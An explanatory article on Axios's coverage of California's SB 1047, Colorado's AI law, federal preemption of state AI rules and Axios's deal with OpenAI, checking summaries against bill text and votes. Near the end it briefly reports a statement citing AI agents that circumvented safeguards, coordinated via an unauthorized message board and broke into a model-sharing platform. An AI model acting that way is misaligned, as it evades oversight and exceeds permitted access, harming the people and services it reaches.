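# Ina Fried's coverage of state AI laws, SB 1047 and federal preemption

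## Ina Fried, Axios and the dispute over who regulates AI

Ina Fried is the chief technology correspondent at Axios, an American news company that publishes short articles and email newsletters. She and several colleagues write AI+, its daily newsletter on artificial intelligence. Starting in 2024, Axios followed a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI in the United States. The dispute involved SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models (the most capable AI models), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It also involved the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide, for instance, who gets a job or a home. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried unsuccessfully to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

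Fried had spent most of her career covering computers and phones. According to the World Economic Forum's *Ina Turpen Fried*, she worked at the Orange County Register and the Orange County Business Journal, covered computer chips for Bridge News, and then spent a decade at the technology news site CNET, covering companies including Microsoft and Apple. HBO Max's *Ina Fried*, a page for Axios's documentary series, dates her arrival at CNET to May 2000. She later covered mobile technology at All Things Digital and at Recode, where she was a senior editor. At Axios she was lead author of Login, a daily technology newsletter, and her Axios staff page, *Ina Fried*, now lists AI+ as her newsletter. She also hosts Axios's AI+ Summit conferences, according to the notes to her interview on the Masters of Scale podcast, *We read the AI fine print so you don't have to*.

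### The Axios format

An Axios story opens with a sentence or two of news and then breaks into short items, each under a label that tells the reader what kind of information is coming. "Why it matters" gives the reason to care. "The other side" brings in opponents, "Yes, but" adds a complication, and "The bottom line" closes with a verdict. Most of the rest is bullet points of a sentence or two. Jim VandeHei, the company's chief executive, founded Axios with colleagues in 2017 on a bet that people with shrinking attention spans would read bite-size newsletters, as CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) tells it. (CJR is the Columbia Journalism Review.)

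The items are short. The AI+ edition that Axios (2024) sent out on June 26, 2024 led with SB 1047 and was 919 words long, which Axios estimated as a three-and-a-half-minute read. The 919 words also included an interview about the U.S. Digital Service, a news roundup and a tip on folding shirts with a cardboard box.

This tells a reader with little time a lot, including that somebody disagrees, but it often leaves out why. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes two sentences from the employees' statement. Under "Yes, but", it reports OpenAI's claim that the bill will slow innovation, without explaining how, and lists politicians and trade groups that also oppose the bill.

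The coverage also leaves out legal detail. The stand-alone version of the June newsletter item, Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024), says the bill covered only models above "a very high threshold" of computing power and money, but gives no figure. The same story reports that about 140 startup founders warned the bill would drive AI talent out of California, and that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would not apply to startups. The figure would have helped readers judge who was right.

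The label "The other side" is also slightly misleading, because the dispute did not quite have two sides. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reports that the AI developer Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after winning changes to it, while Elon Musk backed it and OpenAI opposed it. The article offers only a little judgment of its own. Two sentences suggest that Musk's motives may be more complicated than a wish for regulation, and the one-sentence bottom line is that California wants to be first while Congress delays.

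### Preemption, with and without a federal rule

Preemption, which rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it applies when a state law conflicts with a federal one, or when Congress intends to be the only regulator of a whole field. Express preemption is when a federal statute explicitly bars states from enforcing certain laws. R Street, a think tank, had signed a letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, but its definition is the standard one.

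When Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with federal ones. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) review a century of examples, of which car exhaust is perhaps the clearest. California set the first limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s, over the industry's objections. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, car makers started asking for a national standard. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, though it let California apply for a waiver. Manufacturers then had at most two sets of rules to follow, which they could accept.

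The 2025 proposal was instead a moratorium, which would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years without creating federal rules to replace them. For example, a state might require companies to check hiring software for racial bias before using it. If a federal standard preempted that law, companies would follow whatever the standard required instead. Under the moratorium, they would have had no AI-specific duty to check, though ordinary discrimination law would still have applied because the moratorium covered only laws that specifically target AI.

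Fu and Phillips-Robins think the debate muddled these two things, with people arguing for and against preemption in the abstract when the practical choice was whether the federal government should regulate AI itself. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also set up a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved. If so, the House version of the moratorium was open to challenge in court. The Senate version instead made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, according to a summary by the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell (Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). The nearest thing to a precedent in the history they recount is probably the airline law of 1978, which cut back federal regulation and barred states from regulating fares and routes, though a federal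 agency continued to regulate air safety.

Whether AI needs a single national rule depends on which part of AI is being regulated. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that uniform rules suit industries where scale matters most and the product is much the same everywhere, which describes the building of large AI models fairly well. Uses of AI in mortgages or policing fall in areas that states have long regulated. They would override a single state that gets ahead of the rest only if its rule is out of line with other states' rules, is flawed in substance, and has a real chance of becoming the national rule in practice. In September 2025 they found no state that met all three conditions. Later that month Newsom signed SB 53, a California law that makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By April 2026, in *California cements its role as the national testing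 ground for AI rules* (2026), Axios' reporters thought AI companies would likely treat California's rules as a national standard, which bears on the third condition. Whether those rules are flawed is a separate question, and SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, where Fu and Phillips-Robins saw value in letting states experiment.

Many people on both sides of the SB 1047 fight accepted that Congress could override the states. OpenAI and other critics wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Wiener told reporters that he would support a strong federal law that preempted California's, but doubted that Congress would pass one. He has kept to this position. In February 2026, he recommended SB 53 as a model for a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

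It therefore matters a good deal whether the federal rule or the halt to state rules comes first. In March 2026, the White House held that states should back off in almost all cases until a federal framework passed, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). A bipartisan House proposal that June tried to do both at once by combining a federal framework with a three-year preemption of state AI laws (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

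The main events in the coverage took place over about seventeen months. The California dates and votes come from the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and those for Congress come from the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 in the California Senate.
- August 28–29, 2024: the Assembly passes the bill 48–16 and the Senate gives final approval 30–9.
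- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes it.
- May 2025: the US House of Representatives approves a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill.
- July 1, 2025: the US Senate votes 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

### Who wrote what

Fried has a confirmed credit on one story about these events, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* of September 30, 2024. It ends with an editor's note that "Axios' Ina Fried contributed reporting," a line news organizations use for a reporter who supplied material to a story someone else wrote. Much of the story consists of statements that Newsom, Google, OpenAI and others emailed or posted online, and it is unknown which material came from Fried.

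Her colleague Ashley Gold wrote the July 25, 2024 exclusive on Anthropic and the bill. *Mills to cover AI for Axios* (Roush, 2026) describes Gold and Maria Curi as Axios's technology policy reporters, and state laws are part of that beat. The July 31, 2025 edition of Axios's Pro newsletter on tech policy lists both as contacts (Axios, 2025). The newsletter devoted its May 27, 2025 edition to the House moratorium, which it presented as an attempt to stop states just as they had begun to regulate (Axios, 2025). Gold also interviewed Wiener on stage at the AI+ Summit in San Francisco in December 2025, according to a picture caption in *California lawmaker warns government isn't prepared for AI's impact on workers* (Axios, 2025).

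Several of the main Axios stories have no confirmed author. These include the three SB 1047 articles of June 26, August 28 and September 9, 2024; *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025), published on July 3, two days after the Senate vote; *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025); and the two 2026 stories on California and the White House. They may well have run with bylines, but until those are confirmed, "Axios reported" is the accurate way to cite them.

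Of these, the June 26 story is the most likely to be Fried's, because it led that day's AI+. The edition opens with a first-person note about self-driving taxis in San Francisco and ends by thanking two editors and a copy editor. But a story's appearance in AI+ does not establish who wrote it. The second item in that edition had appeared first on Axios Pro. More recently, Madison Mills joined as co-author in February 2026, and the sign-up line in the April 29 edition (Axios, 2026) names Fried, Mills, Gold and Curi.

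No other signed piece by Fried on state AI laws or preemption from 2023 to 2026 has been confirmed, though others could easily exist, since a daily newsletter publishes so much in three years. In late March 2026, her staff page listed five recent stories, on subjects such as OpenAI's video app, Nvidia's chip sales to China and AI help with basketball brackets. None dealt with state law, but the list covered barely a week.

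### Axios's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a stake in both disputes. It opposed SB 1047, and Ghaffary (2024) reported that it had registered lobbyists working on the bill. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that some technology leaders, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of a moratorium when Senator Ted Cruz floated it at a hearing in May 2025.

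OpenAI also pays Axios. The two companies announced a three-year agreement on January 15, 2025, after the veto and before the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that day that OpenAI would fund new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT would answer users' questions with summaries and quotations from Axios stories, with credit and links, and Axios could build its own products on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's announcement (2025) describes the same four newsrooms and a "content partnership".

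CJR reported in August 2026 that the agreement now covered thirteen local newsletters and let OpenAI train its models on Axios's free, published coverage. The companies would not disclose how much OpenAI pays or whether the deal prevents Axios from suing it.

VandeHei told Nieman Lab (*OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms*, 2025) that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI" and that the two sides had spent six months working out the idea. Those talks had therefore probably begun by the summer of 2024, while Axios was covering SB 1047. CJR reports that VandeHei was talking to several AI companies, and to leaders including Altman, as early as late 2023. None of this shows that the business side affected the reporting, but it does mean that coverage published before the January 2025 announcement did not necessarily predate the relationship.

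There is little evidence about Axios' editorial independence beyond its own statement. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), which covers another of OpenAI's media deals, includes a disclosure of Axios' agreement with the company that ends "Axios has editorial independence." VandeHei told CJR that the contract doesn't mention independence because both sides assumed it: "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write." CJR reports no case of OpenAI influencing a story, and notes that Axios has kept covering damaging allegations against the company, including ones about ChatGPT's part in teenage suicides.

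Axios is weaker on disclosure. CJR found that Axios leaves the agreement out of most of its coverage of OpenAI, unless a story is about media deals. The April 29, 2026 edition of AI+, for example, has three items on OpenAI, including one on the company missing its revenue targets, but doesn't disclose the agreement. An unnamed Axios employee told CJR that the lack of transparency had added to unease among reporters. VandeHei responded that readers can decide for themselves whether the coverage is biased, but that is harder for readers who don't know about the deal.

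## What the coverage took from bills, amendments and votes

Bills and roll calls are the easiest part of the coverage to check, because anyone can read the originals. Axios's short descriptions of SB 1047 are reliable on the bill's purpose and which way the amendments moved it, but less reliable on the conditions attached to each rule, some of which determined whom the bill applied to and when the state could sue.

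### SB 1047 in June 2024

Axios (2024) summarized SB 1047 in its AI+ edition of June 26, 2024. Companies that made frontier models would have to test them, certify that they were safe, and have a "kill switch" to shut them down at any time. The attorney general could sue companies if their technology caused "critical harms", and a new Frontier Model Division within a state agency would set and enforce the standards. These rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power and cost.

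The figures that Axios left out are in the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version that both houses passed that August. The bill covered a model if training it both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. It also regulated large computing clusters, starting with those capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

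The $100 million threshold greatly weakens the objections of startup founders who opposed the bill, since a company that trained its own model for $5 million was far below it. Founders who built on someone else's large model had more reason to worry, because the bill had a separate rule for them. Axios also reported that the threshold covered the cost to "train and operate" a model, but the enrolled text counted only training costs, so a model that was cheap to train but very expensive to run for millions of users would have been exempt.

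"Critical harms" had a fairly narrow meaning. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

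Testing was one of many duties in SB 1047. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety protocol that included its planned tests and the conditions for shutting the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. A short newsletter item could hardly include all of this, but the audits mattered because without them the state would mostly have had to rely on a company's own account of its compliance.

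The "kill switch" requirement was also narrower than it sounds, covering only models and modified copies under the developer's own control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* made this point in August 2024 in response to claims that the bill would outlaw open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The center was not neutral, because its affiliated Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, but the enrolled text confirms the point. Axios mentioned in the same June edition that critics feared for open-source AI, and knowing the limit on the requirement would have helped readers judge that fear.

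### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a heavily amended bill on August 15. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes in a letter to the committee's chair. Axios listed the main ones in its story on the divided tech world, shortly before the full Assembly voted.

The list began with criminal penalties, which Axios correctly reported were gone, while civil penalties remained. The enforcement section of the enrolled text contains only civil remedies. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, describes the deleted penalty as one for perjury, or lying under oath. The risk of prosecution therefore seems to have come from making false statements to the state rather than from building a model that went wrong. That fits Wiener's complaint in June that talk of "developers going to jail" was misinformation.

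Under SB 1047's enrolled text, the attorney general could sue over any violation, whether or not anyone had been harmed. Neither Axios nor KQED described this quite correctly. Axios reported that the attorney general would now have to wait for a harm before seeking civil penalties. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* went further and reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

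Harm mattered mainly for the largest penalty, which was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that meant up to about $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. The penalty could apply to a violation that injured one person or damaged property, or to one that caused no harm but posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety."

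SB 1047 would have let the attorney general act before anyone got hurt, though a reader of Axios's summary might think the state had to wait. If a company had released a covered model in 2026 without testing it, the state could have gone to court immediately, asked for an order making the company comply, and sought its own legal costs. Before any harm occurred, it could have collected the 10 percent penalty only if the court agreed that the public was at imminent risk. Smaller penalties, such as those for retaliating against whistleblowers or for cloud companies that broke the bill's rules for them, required no harm.

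According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, Anthropic asked for civil penalties to be removed except where a violation led to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The legislature adopted nearly that wording, but Axios left out the part about imminent risk. The June newsletter similarly mentioned lawsuits only where a model caused critical harms, but the bill at that point apparently allowed penalties before any harm, which is why Anthropic objected.

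Axios also correctly reported that the Frontier Model Division, "a new regulatory body just for AI", was gone. The fees that the division could have charged under an earlier text of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, were gone too. But the enrolled bill would have created another new body just for AI, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Its members would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, two academics, and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board would have had a narrower job than the division, approving regulations written by the Government Operations Agency, including updates to the computing thresholds, before they took effect. Enforcement would have stayed with the attorney general.

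The fourth change replaced the legal standard of "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care". Axios called this "a lower standard", which is fair, because a developer would no longer have had to vouch for its model's safety, only to act as a sensible company would in its position. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks.

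One provision of the bill kept a stricter rule, barring a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause a critical harm, without mentioning care. On its face, a developer who took care but misjudged the risk could still have broken this rule, though a court might well have read it together with the rest of the bill.

Anthropic had also asked the legislature to drop the requirement that cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, but that requirement is still in the enrolled text.

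### The fine-tuning rule and Axios's correction

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on more data, often to adapt it to a particular job, and usually costs far less than building a model from scratch. According to Axios, the bill would not count an open-source developer who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning as a "developer", and liability would rest with the original developer.

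Suppose two companies start from the same covered model, which a large lab has released for download. The first spends $4 million training it to draft insurance letters. That company isn't a developer under the bill, so it needs no safety protocol, auditor or shutdown plan. The second spends $40 million and uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train it further. The bill treats the result as a new covered model and gives the second company the same duties as the lab that built the original.

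Axios's summary gives the right result for both of these companies, but a fine-tuner also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations to count as a developer. That would cost $30 million at the price the bill's main thresholds imply, $100 million for 10^26 operations. A third company that spent $20 million at this price would exceed the $10 million threshold but not be a developer. The $10 million threshold would have changed the result only once computing power cost less than a third of that price. The rule also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, not just open-source developers.

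Axios corrected its story on liability for fine-tuned models. According to the editor's note, if someone spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning, "any liability would rest with the model's original developer." The note doesn't include the earlier wording, so it is hard to tell how serious the mistake was.

The corrected version is probably what the legislature intended, but the bill's wording differs, apparently because of a drafting error. The original developer had duties for its own model and for certain modified copies, which the bill called derivatives. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if it stayed within the limit on operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the first company's $4 million version was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so nobody had duties for it as such.

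The lab would probably not have escaped responsibility altogether. It would have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests assessed the risk of later modifications, and it could still have been held responsible for a critical harm that its model had materially enabled. But "any liability" is also too strong in the other direction. The bill left other laws in place, so anyone harmed by the insurance letters could still have sued the first company under ordinary law.

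### Counting the votes

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, according to the official roll call in its *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). KQED gave two other results in one article, 41–16 in the text and 41–9 in a photo caption.

The counts probably differ because they were taken at different times. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so 41–9 looks like the tally when SB 1047 reached that threshold, with more members still to be counted. A count of 45–11 probably came between that point and the final tally. The 41–16 figure seems to combine the early yes votes with the final no votes. The journal records vote changes on several other bills that day but none on SB 1047, so members probably did not switch sides afterward. It also shows that thirteen members who had answered that morning's roll call did not vote on the bill, a detail none of the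 news counts include.

The Senate voted on SB 1047 twice. The 32–1 vote in Axios's August story was from May, before the Assembly's changes, and it matches the count in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing. The Senate voted on the amended bill on August 29. Axios (2024) reported that vote as 29–9 in the next day's AI+, while Bustamante and the Wikipedia article on the bill give 30–9. The enrolled bill records the date but not the count, so only the Senate's roll call can settle this. The 30–9 count is more likely to be right, because Axios was reporting within a day and a single late vote would account for the difference.

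The bill had passed under any of these vote counts. The exact numbers mattered a little more after the veto, because an override requires two-thirds of each house. In the Assembly that is 54 votes, six more than SB 1047 received.

### The Colorado AI Act

SB 1047 applied to models based on their size, whereas the Colorado AI Act applied to AI systems based on their use. An employer who ranked job applicants with a cheap program could have fallen under Colorado's law but not California's bill, while only California's bill would have covered a $200 million model that nobody used for decisions about people. KQED asked Wiener why California hadn't passed one comprehensive law as Colorado had, and he replied that California legislators tend to introduce a separate bill for each issue.

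Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems and gave companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Companies would also have had to assess their systems' impact. Axios did not mention Colorado in the June 26 or August 30 editions of AI+, or in its story on the August amendments.

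The act never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged the act in federal court in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

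Colorado's new law is narrower than the 2024 law it replaced. It covers automated tools that process personal data and "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. Its main requirements are notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, which led Colorado to set up a bipartisan legislative committee whose recommendations became the new law.

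Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Weiser's department issued draft rules on October 6, 2026 and held a hearing on them on October 26. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least a year to comply once the rules were final. The department kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted stronger rules.

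Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July 2026 Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after its repeal.

### What a short summary keeps

A few lines of news can reliably convey what a bill is about, whether it passed and which way an amendment moved it. Axios had the direction right on all five of the August changes. The detail lost is often a single "and" or "or", as in cost *and* operations, or harm *or* imminent risk. Summaries of amendments also tend to include what legislators removed but omit what they replaced it with, as when the board replaced the division.

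In August 2024, these omissions mostly made SB 1047 look weaker than it was. Someone who relied on Axios would have known the industry had won real concessions, but would probably have overestimated how much power the attorney general had lost. That may be good enough for a general reader, but a company trying to work out whether the bill applied to it would have needed to read the text.

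## What it took from companies, politicians and safety advocates

Most of what Axios reported about SB 1047 was other people's opinions, taken from letters, emailed statements, social media posts and a few interviews. A signed letter is good evidence of what a company wants, but not of whether its predictions are right. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody found out whether it would have driven companies out of California or prevented a disaster. Some of the arguments depended on facts that a reporter could have checked in 2024, but Axios rarely had the space to do so.

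### Innovation and companies leaving

The founders' warning about losing AI talent, quoted in Axios' *Industry brawls with lawmakers over California AI safety bill* (2024), came from a letter that the startup investor Y Combinator wrote for them. In an August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) similarly warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's fear that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California."

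Senator Scott Wiener answered OpenAI the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He called the claim that companies would leave California a "tired argument" that the industry had also made about the state's data privacy law. The bill applied to companies doing business in California, so moving their head offices to Texas would not have exempted them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea that companies would leave "just theatre", according to Context's *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California*.

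This answers the claim about head offices well, but Lofgren's other point less well. A company could have stayed in San Francisco and withheld its newest model from Californian customers. That would have been expensive, and four professors who supported the bill thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety testing.

The trade groups had a more specific complaint, which Axios left out even though they shared their letter with Axios first. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups pointed out that the bill's $100 million threshold depended on average cloud prices, while large customers negotiate their own discounts. This might have left a developer unsure whether it met the threshold, but only if its costs were close to $100 million.

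### Open-source developers

Axios gave the open-source objection only one line in June, and it deserved more. In a coalition letter, R Street Institute and its co-signers accepted that the bill wouldn't ban any existing open-source model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Once a lab posts a model for download, it can't take the model back or control how strangers use it. If the lab might still be liable for that use, it has a reason to keep the model private. Startups and academics who rely on free models would then lose access to the best ones, even though the bill put no duties on these users.

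*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes a different worry from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, that developers wouldn't build on a model its maker might have to shut down. Wiener's amendments addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. They did less about the incentive to keep models private, but some supporters presumably wanted labs to hesitate before releasing models openly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the four professors, argued that open models could do irreversible harm (Kohler, 2024).

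### Whether to leave it to Washington

OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate AI risks involving biological and nuclear weapons. It wrote that these are national security matters, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. It also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws, though it saw a role for states on narrower problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

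Wiener answered, as he usually did, that Congress was unlikely to act. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, added that if Congress did, "it can preempt CA legislation", Digital Trends reported.

In August 2024 the patchwork of state AI laws was still mostly a prediction, because SB 1047 was the only state bill that tried to regulate the most powerful models in general, CJR noted that month.

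Wiener also claimed that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", which is nearly true. OpenAI objected to state officials overseeing the safety protocols, but it didn't identify anything wrong with the protocols or the tests.

### The case for the bill

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made the supporters' argument most fully in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They warned that people could misuse the next generation of AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, possibly within years, and called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The bill required no license, let companies assess their own risks, and didn't make them automatically liable for a catastrophe.

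The trade groups replied that these harms were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was mainly about models that didn't exist yet, so the lack of past disasters was weak evidence about their risks. The groups also cited research concluding that language models can't acquire new skills on their own and therefore pose no existential threat.

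That claim is less convincing now. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a September 2026 statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener and two other state legislators cited reports that OpenAI's agents had circumvented safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reported events fell far short of mass casualties, and they don't establish that SB 1047 would have prevented them.

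Wiener also argued that the bill only required large labs to do the testing they had already promised. Sixteen companies had committed in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic (2024) noted in a July letter to the legislature. But a company can revise a promise whenever it likes. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product, which is a reason to be careful about writing such policies into law.

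Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that companies "just don't want to face that accountability". That claim about motives doesn't fit every company that wanted changes. Anthropic asked the state not to penalize companies before any harm occurred, but wanted developers to share liability if a poor safety plan led to a catastrophe.

Anthropic also had an answer to the trade groups' view that the law should punish whoever misuses a model. A laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. This argument is weaker for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals with further training.

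Axios reported on September 9 that "around 120" current and former employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement supporting the bill. Other accounts counted at least 113. Axios may have rounded up, or more people may have signed later. Three weeks after the Axios report, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed "120+ employees" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The difference hardly matters, because the signers volunteered and neither count measures what most employees thought. Axios also named four companies as the signers' employers, but one signer it mentioned, Rob Keele, worked at a fifth, Elon Musk's xAI.

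### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic wrote in its July letter that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form". The company promised support if the legislature made all the changes it had requested, and said it "may or may not" support the bill with only some of them. Two days later, Axios ran its exclusive under the neutral headline *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024).

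The legislature made some of the changes Anthropic had proposed. On August 21, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

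A week later, Axios described this as "cautious support" that followed "certain changes". The description gets the direction right and makes clear that the bill had changed as well as the company's view of it. But it slightly overstates the support, because Amodei never asked Newsom to sign, and Axios left out the remaining objections. A Reuters report by Nidumolu quoted the sentence about not being certain, which was short and gave readers more information.

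Anthropic sounded less favorable toward SB 1047 in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 and contrasted that law's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the earlier bill.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. It would have applied strict standards to a large model used for trivial tasks but not to a small model used for important decisions. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since small, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

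The Axios veto story that credited Fried quoted Newsom's complaint about trivial uses but not his complaint about small models. More importantly, it left out his answer to the argument that states should stay out. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Someone who read only Axios could have taken the veto as a victory for OpenAI's view that Washington should regulate frontier models, even though Newsom had rejected the idea that California had no role.

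Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill for going too far and not far enough. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted to regulate how AI is used. But such rules do little to stop someone from using a general-purpose model to build a weapon, which was the danger the bill was written to address. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote on the Substack thezvi that he doubted Newsom's stated reasons were the real ones, and argued that a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, which gives this some support because that law also singles out large frontier developers. But it demands much less of them, so he may have minded the narrow focus less.

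Axios quoted the reactions to the veto at more length than it had quoted the arguments. Google and OpenAI thanked Newsom, and OpenAI offered to work with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, none of which is closely related to frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity". In his office's full statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

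Nancy Pelosi and Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that backed the bill, disagreed about who benefited from Newsom's veto. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate AI, while Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Axios printed both reactions without comment. The bill's direct duties fell on the largest developers, which supports Accountable Tech's reading, though Pelosi could have pointed to startups that depend on those developers' models.

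### Who got quoted

Axios's August 28 story on the divided tech world named far more opponents than supporters, but nearly all the quoted words came from supporters.

| Side | Quoted | Named but not quoted | Words quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Musk, Wiener, Klein | Anthropic | 98 |
| Opponents | OpenAI, a joint letter from eight groups | Pelosi, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Software and Information Industry Association | 6 |

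The six words were "stifle innovation" and "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted". Readers learned that many organizations disliked the bill, but not much about why. One sentence could have explained the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection, for example. Its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "premature" and a duplication of federal work.

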